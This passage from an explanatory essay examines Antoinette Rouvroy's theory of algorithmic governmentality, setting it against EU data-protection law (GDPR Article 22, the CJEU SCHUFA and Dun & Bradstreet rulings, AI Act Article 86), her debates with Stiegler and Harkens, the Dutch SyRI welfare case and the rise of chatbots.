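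The treaty's official commentary is more favourable to Rouvroy's approach than the articles are. It explains that people facing a purely automated decision should be able to argue that a profile is irrelevant to their situation, and gives credit assessment by software as an example. The woman who missed payments during chemotherapy could make this argument. However, she would have to raise it herself, and she loses the right if a law authorises the automated decision and provides other safeguards.

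Convention 108+ binds only states that ratify it. De Terwangne counted fifteen in November 2020.

### Article 22 and the credit score

For most people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016, matters more in practice. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to reach a human, state a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

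The consent exception is hard to reconcile with Rouvroy's report, in which she calls the requirement of free and informed consent "purely illusory". She argues that people accept default settings because each data trace seems trivial and refusing takes effort, and that companies design the choice with this in mind.

The issue she raised about recommendations came before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that, on this view, SCHUFA would not have to explain the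 score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not do so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judges closed this gap by treating the credit score as the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. They noted that banks refused a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score was low, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. They were also concerned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*.

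This is close to Rouvroy's argument that a recommendation can decide a case while a human formally remains in charge. The judges did not cite her theory and based their conclusion only on how lenders behave. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it was far from obvious that a score counts as a decision, and the judges relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do. Lenders and agencies may therefore be able to keep a score outside Article 22 if the bank can show that it gives real weight to other things, such as an interview or proof of income. From Rouvroy's point of view, that would be a good result, provided that the interview is genuine.

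### An answer to the doubt about explanation

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her credit as too low. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and another court then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

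That suggestion answers much of Rouvroy's charge that explanation is unrealistic. Suppose the operator requires a score of 600 and the customer has 585. The company can run its model again with one entry changed each time. Without an unpaid bill from three years ago she would score 640, with five years at her present address instead of one she would score 605, and with a different phone number she would still score 585. She now knows that a change to either the bill or her time at the address would have been enough, and that the phone number made no difference. The company only has to be able to run the model to find this out, even if it doesn't understand how the model works inside.

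This method is limited because a model with hundreds of inputs allows a vast number of comparisons, and the company chooses which ones to report. Some comparisons involve combinations that hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The judges also require more than comparisons, and a company that cannot describe the principles it applied will find it hard to comply. Rouvroy treated opacity as a fact about self-learning systems that the law must adjust to, but the judgment makes it a risk for the company that chooses such a system.

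Rouvroy's other objection still applies. Suppose the customer moved recently because her landlord sold the house. She can learn from the comparison that she lost the contract because she moved, but the judgment does not require anyone to explain why a forced move should count against her. She can use what she has learned to contest the decision under Article 22. This is a real gain over 2016, when Rouvroy expected people to have little to contest with, but it is still less than the reasons Rouvroy wanted them to have.

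The company also cannot withhold an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes the explanation would reveal them, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, is somewhat closer to Rouvroy's wording. It gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations from an organisation that bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain both the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision need not be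 fully automated, so the right can help a claimant whose caseworker simply followed the system's output. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and it does not mention the person's circumstances.

### The digital omnibus

These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Its draft of Article 22 would let a company treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would make the contract exception much easier to use, although people could still ask for a human to intervene.

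EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and must still negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The definition matters for Rouvroy's first problem because a narrower one would let organisations build and use more profiles outside data protection law. The current GDPR text applies until the negotiators agree and the changes take effect.

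Trade union researchers have objected that the Commission made its proposal without a full impact assessment and that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports their study and notes that Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend workers' rights. Rouvroy and Berns expected little from giving individuals control over "their" data, but the drivers used an individual right for a collective purpose, which is a reason to value such rights more highly than the theory does.

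## Disputes over the theory and its fit with present AI, 2014 to 2026

On 7 October 2014, before she drafted any amendments for the Council of Europe, Rouvroy presented and defended her theory at a public seminar that the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler ran at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (2016), the English transcript of their exchange, Stiegler accepts most of her description of profiling but disagrees with her about where it will lead.

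### Truth, work and law: the debate with Stiegler

"Regime of truth" is Foucault's term for the procedures by which a society establishes what it takes to be true. In a criminal trial, for instance, witnesses testify, the accused may confess, and they have to stand by what they said. Rouvroy saw big data as a crisis for all such regimes rather than a new one, because an authority that relies on profiles needs nobody to testify or confess. In *La vie n'est pas donnée*, Rouvroy (2017) went further and wrote that there is nothing true about profiles, which are merely useful for speeding up decisions. This is an overstatement, because a profile can be wrong, as when a lender's profile gives a group of customers a 30% chance of default and only 5% of them default.

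Rouvroy was also more careful in Paris than in the 2013 paper to distinguish what data scientists do from what she called the ideology of big data. Data scientists work hard to produce "raw" data, and in cleaning them they remove the context that gave each item its meaning. The ideology is to regard the result as if it had come straight from nature. This distinction largely answers the objection that people make choices before any software can find a pattern, because she now attributes the denial of those choices only to the ideology.

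Stiegler thought a society governed in this way would destroy itself. His first reason concerned knowledge. In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, had claimed that correlations in large datasets made theory obsolete. Stiegler replied that replacing theory with correlations abolishes the difference between fact and law, on which judges and mathematicians both depend. He called law a promise people make to each other, knowing the world will never fully live up to it. He also borrowed Immanuel Kant's distinction between understanding, which analyses experience, and reason, which sets goals. He thought a machine can take over understanding, but somebody still has to set the goals.

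In one of Rouvroy's own examples, a life insurer could search online forums for customers who are victims of domestic violence and charge them more because they are more likely to die early. The higher risk may well be real, but more data cannot settle whether the victims should pay for it.

His second reason was that if companies automate most jobs, they also eliminate the wages that pay for their products. He expected the next ten years to be terrifying and said that Amazon was about to replace its workers with robots. Amazon had about 150,000 employees at the time. Ten years later it had about 1.5 million, and it also used many robots. One company is not enough to judge the whole economy, but his timing was clearly wrong.

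Stiegler did not want to ban any of this technology. He hoped people could use the time it saved for what the Romans called *otium*, free time for study and thought, once a privilege of the nobility. The new rule of law he had in mind would restore the difference between fact and law and let people "de-automatise", or interrupt an automatic process to interpret its results and decide for themselves.

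Rouvroy agreed with Stiegler about reason and law but put more weight on the body. Stiegler had said that everything can be digitised but not everything can be reduced to calculation. She answered that illness, physical suffering and death affect people in ways that data do not capture, and that people could not bear living together without the empathy this produces. She also defended the law's own way of establishing truth. A confession counts in court because the law gives it that value, whatever actually happened, and she feared that lawyers were giving up this independence by deferring to economists and other suppliers of facts.

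On this point, Stiegler's position is easier to defend than Rouvroy's. Innocent people sometimes confess, and courts need outside facts, such as DNA evidence, to free them. A judge can welcome such facts and still hold that facts alone do not settle what people owe one another.

At the end of the debate, Rouvroy said that data mining and profiling were symptoms of a kind of laziness, a growing readiness to let algorithms decide. Two years later, she was looking for the cause in capitalism.

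### New, or neoliberalism continued

Foucault described neoliberalism as a way of governing that extends market competition into the rest of life and encourages people to run themselves like small businesses. A student who compares degrees by future salary has learned to think this way. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy contrasted algorithmic governmentality with neoliberalism, arguing that neoliberal government produces the subjects it needs, whereas profiling bypasses subjects altogether.

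In *The Ghost in the Legal Machine* (2018), Adam Harkens, then a legal scholar at Queen's University Belfast, rejects the contrast. He treats algorithms as instruments that any political programme can use, and argues that they suit neoliberalism particularly well because they allow what the sociologists Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose call "government at a distance". Officials set up budgets, audits and markets, and people then adjust their own behaviour to the resulting figures. Harkens thinks that such a system does produce the subjects it requires, because they only have to take part in the market with some knowledge of themselves, whether or not it is accurate.

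He gives online advertising as an example. While a web page loads, software offers the visitor's profile to advertisers, whose software bids for the space within milliseconds. The profile may be wrong about the visitor's interests, but the data broker still earns money and the visitor still sees the advertiser's brand. An advertiser may sensibly choose a cheap, inaccurate service over an expensive, accurate one.

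Harkens was answering Rouvroy's earlier chapter, but Rouvroy had already changed her position by 2018. In *La gouvernementalité algorithmique*, Rouvroy (2016) calls algorithmic governmentality a radicalisation of capitalism and neoliberalism and also their "immune strategy", meaning that it protects them from whatever could interrupt or redirect them, such as a birth, a death, or a person who refuses to do what she is capable of doing. She also grants that it produces a particular kind of subject after all. Individuals who no longer have to account for themselves become endlessly comparable and compete with everyone else, with no shared norm of merit or need to limit the competition.

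Rouvroy still considered the indifference to life new. Foucault's biopower aimed to keep a population healthy and productive, and the economist Gary Becker's theory of human capital describes people who invest in their own abilities. Both concern people who live through time. Rouvroy argues that profiling deals only with opportunities detected in the present and takes no account of ageing or exhaustion. This is hard to reconcile with her favourite case, life insurance. A life insurer's profits depend on how its customers age, so it has every reason to take an interest in their ageing, even if it does nothing to look after them.

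By 2022 the contrast had mostly disappeared. In the interview *Re-Imagining a ‘We’ Beyond the Gathering of Reductions* (Athanasiadou, Klumbytė and Rouvroy), Rouvroy uses "digital neoliberalism" as another name for algorithmic governmentality and describes it as only the latest recombination of capitalism.

Car insurance illustrates the remaining disagreement. Harkens's account fits insurers whose customers know the criterion used to set their premiums, while Rouvroy's fits insurers whose customers do not. Some British insurers put a box in the car that records how the customer drives. A customer who knows about the box brakes more gently and gets a discount, which is how a neoliberal government would want her to behave. If another insurer secretly raised her premium because of what she buys at the supermarket, she would not know what to change. Rouvroy said in 2020 that pricing by driving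 behaviour could have positive aspects, but called pricing by supermarket purchases highly problematic.

Harkens's other concern is legal practice. Lawyers have their own reasons to welcome profiling, since courts set deadlines and clients want low bills. Firms can use software to search documents, predict how a judge will behave or how long a case will take, and turn away cases that look financially risky. Data from phones and household devices may also make a persuasive story in court, whether or not they are accurate. Harkens bases this on other scholars' work, marketing material and some experience of his own with electronic documents in commercial disputes, and he says researchers still have to test it by watching lawyers and judges at work.

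Harkens also disagrees with Rouvroy about accuracy, which she had set aside. He thinks critics should start from a system's errors, and he cites a case in which they did. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used risk scores from a private company, Northpointe, which calculated them from 137 questions and kept its method secret. Journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants did over the next two years. The scores had wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The journalists did not need to see inside the software to discover this. Harkens's argument is the stronger one, though a score made from 137 questions that people wrote resembles the older statistics more than the data mining Rouvroy had in mind.

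He suggests that a lawyer might even let the other side present algorithmic evidence so they can discredit it in front of the judge. This strategy works for a client who has a lawyer, a hearing and the money for an expert.

### The death of politics and the Dutch welfare case

In March 2020 Rouvroy gave an interview that Green European Journal published as *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*. She said that politics means going beyond the present state of affairs, whereas algorithmic governmentality optimises that state for the benefit of certain interests. In her view, people still imagine other futures, but their imagination no longer counts.

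Rouvroy had given an example in 2017. Emmanuel Macron, then a candidate for the French presidency, had used software to analyse 25,000 answers to a door-to-door questionnaire. She objected that he meant to derive a programme from opinions that people had given individually and never debated together. Her worry is reasonable, but this exercise did not replace politics, because Macron's staff had to choose the questions and his opponents could attack the programme in an ordinary election campaign.

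The interview is less bleak than its title. Rouvroy dismissed online outrage, which she said feeds the companies it is aimed at, and put her hope in people who meet to make something tangible, such as a house or a vegetable garden. She also advised readers to be less fascinated by AI, which she expected to be no more helpful than a hammer or a spade. In support, she cited Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, as saying that an AI would never be more intelligent than a cat. Progress since then has made both comparisons untenable. She also argued that people have to decide which facts matter, a point that does not depend on AI being weak.

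Seven weeks before the interview appeared, a Dutch court case had shown another way to resist. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let the authorities link records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to pick out people who might be committing fraud. They had used it only in what they called problem districts. Several civil rights groups sued the state, joined by the trade union federation FNV. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and the judges found the legislation too opaque and too hard to check to justify the intrusion.

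Nobody can disobey a profile, but the claimants avoided this problem by challenging the legislation that authorised the profiling. They did not need to find anyone who had broken a rule, or even to have the text of the risk model. The right they relied on is part of what Rouvroy called the "fortress" around the individual. She expected little from that fortress, but the claimants used the right on behalf of everyone whose records the state could search.

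The judgment also supports her in another way. The judges could stop the system but could not examine its criteria, so no one in court debated whether, for example, a low water bill is a sensible reason to suspect someone. They also accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud, which left the government free to try again with better safeguards. SyRI rested on legislation that opponents could challenge, whereas a shop or an advertiser usually needs no such legislation to profile its customers.

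Rouvroy also doubted that people could organise around groups that only software recognises. The Dutch case is only a partial counterexample, since residents know which district they live in. Her argument fits digital border controls better. In *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives*, Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche (2024) found that the software used in these controls sorts people into shifting "clusters" that defy stable collective representation. Two travellers in the same cluster may not share a country or a language, and have no way of finding each other.

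Studies of ordinary users show that their reactions to algorithmic filtering depend heavily on how much of it they can see. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and showed them what the site's software had left out of their news feeds. More than half had not known that software was selecting the posts. Participants had often assumed that posts were missing because friends had chosen to exclude them. Many were surprised and angry at first, but by the end most were satisfied with their feeds. In a follow-up two to six months later, their satisfaction had changed little, but they used the site more actively and felt more in control of it.

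These findings partly support Rouvroy's critique and partly challenge it. Most of the users had been governed without noticing, as she would expect, and had misread their friendships as a result. Yet a fairly simple display let them relate to the selection, which is hard to imagine on her account of the statistical double. But users can feel in control of a news feed without controlling it, and Rouvroy feared this kind of contentment.

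Professionals have more room to push back. Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in Practice* compared web newsrooms with criminal courts by observing both, much like the research Harkens called for a year later. In both, she found a gap between what managers intended the algorithms to do and what they actually did. Journalists and legal staff dragged their feet, gamed the numbers or openly criticised the tools. Rouvroy's picture of the official who gives in to the software is therefore too uniform. A defendant, however, cannot drag his feet; he depends on someone else being willing to ignore his score, and may never learn whether they did.

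In a 2022 interview with Athanasiadou and colleagues, Rouvroy proposed, "very tentatively", a transnational constitution that would bind technology companies as well as states. It would have to take account of those who leave no digital traces, including future generations and people in less connected parts of the world. She also wanted consent to data processing to become a collective right as well as an individual one, on the principle that government is legitimate only with the consent of the governed. She said the question is how to keep "life in the loop", and not only the human.

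This would address the part of the Dutch case that the judges did not rule on, because a community could then refuse a use of data before anyone built the system. But Rouvroy does not explain who would write the constitution, who would vote on behalf of the unborn, or which court could enforce it against a company in another country. Until somebody answers these questions, people who want to stop a profiling system can learn more from the claimants in The Hague than from Rouvroy.

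### Chatbots and the return of language

The theory dates from a time when profiling was mostly silent. In the 2014 debate Rouvroy said that the value of language had fallen sharply and that "we are no longer in language". Chatbots make this claim hard to maintain, because developers train them on enormous quantities of text and users exchange sentences with them. No statement by Rouvroy on generative AI since 2022, or on catastrophic risk from AI or AI alignment, has come to light, so others have to work out what her theory implies about these subjects.

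Lagdameo (2025), in *Digital Governmentality*, applies Foucault to large language models such as ChatGPT and argues that they bring new modes of subjectivation, in which their predictions and interface design shape how users conduct themselves. Rouvroy and Berns emphasize the opposite, that profiling leaves people fewer occasions to become subjects. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, for example, gives an account of herself, because she has to describe what happened, defend her part in it and answer questions.

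A defender of the theory could reply that the language is only on the surface. *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, an article on generative AI and Foucault, describes such systems as probabilistic models that typically produce output by sampling in response to a prompt. Software first splits the training text into short pieces and turns each into numbers. The model learns to estimate which piece is likely to come next. To generate text, it picks a piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This resembles Rouvroy's account of raw data, which computers can process regardless of its meaning. Much of the training text has also lost its context, so a joke, a confession and a sales pitch all become material for the same predictions.

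The reply is right about the mechanism, but it does not justify the claim about governing. The theory holds that organisations influence people through signals and reflexes, without appealing to their understanding. A chatbot that persuades a man to see a doctor, or to buy a certain phone, gives him reasons that he can understand, question and reject, however the software arrived at them. If anything, the older worry about propaganda fits chatbots better than the newer worry about profiling that people don't notice.

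Rouvroy's 2014 complaint that "the machine answers in your place" has gained force, though, because people now ask machines to answer for them. She meant that a profile stands in for a person's own account before she can give it. If a man loses a benefit and has a chatbot write his appeal, he may still account for himself. If he tells it why he missed the appointment, corrects the draft and signs it, he has done so, perhaps better than he could have alone. If he pastes in the refusal and sends off whatever comes back, the office receives a plausible excuse that nobody has given. An official who receives hundreds of such letters may stop reading them and go back to the profile, in which case the chatbot would have made it more attractive to govern without hearing from people.

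The two kinds can also work together. A company that runs a chatbot can build profiles from users' conversations, which reveal far more than clicks do. Users write their messages on purpose and know what they mean, so the messages are not the trivial traces described in 2013. But users still cannot see which patterns the company finds in their messages or how it later uses those patterns.

Rouvroy's idea that data are like toxic waste needs a similar revision. She argued in 2020 that most data have no meaning when companies collect them, only value as an option on some later use, and in 2022 that companies keep them because storage costs less than deletion. She called the comparison a provocation, meant to stop people treating data as an asset. Developers of language models have since found a later use, on a huge scale, for old forum posts and web pages. People had written these texts for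 quite different purposes, and the texts already had meaning, at least to their authors, when they were collected.

The theory fits chatbots least well when it comes to their rules. Profiling uses unstated norms, whereas chatbot developers write down how a model should behave, for instance when a user asks for medical advice, and train it to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such documents, so anyone can read and criticise the rules, which was impossible with SyRI's indicators. But the companies alone decide what the rules are, and users have no legislature through which to change them. Training also does not guarantee that a model will follow them.
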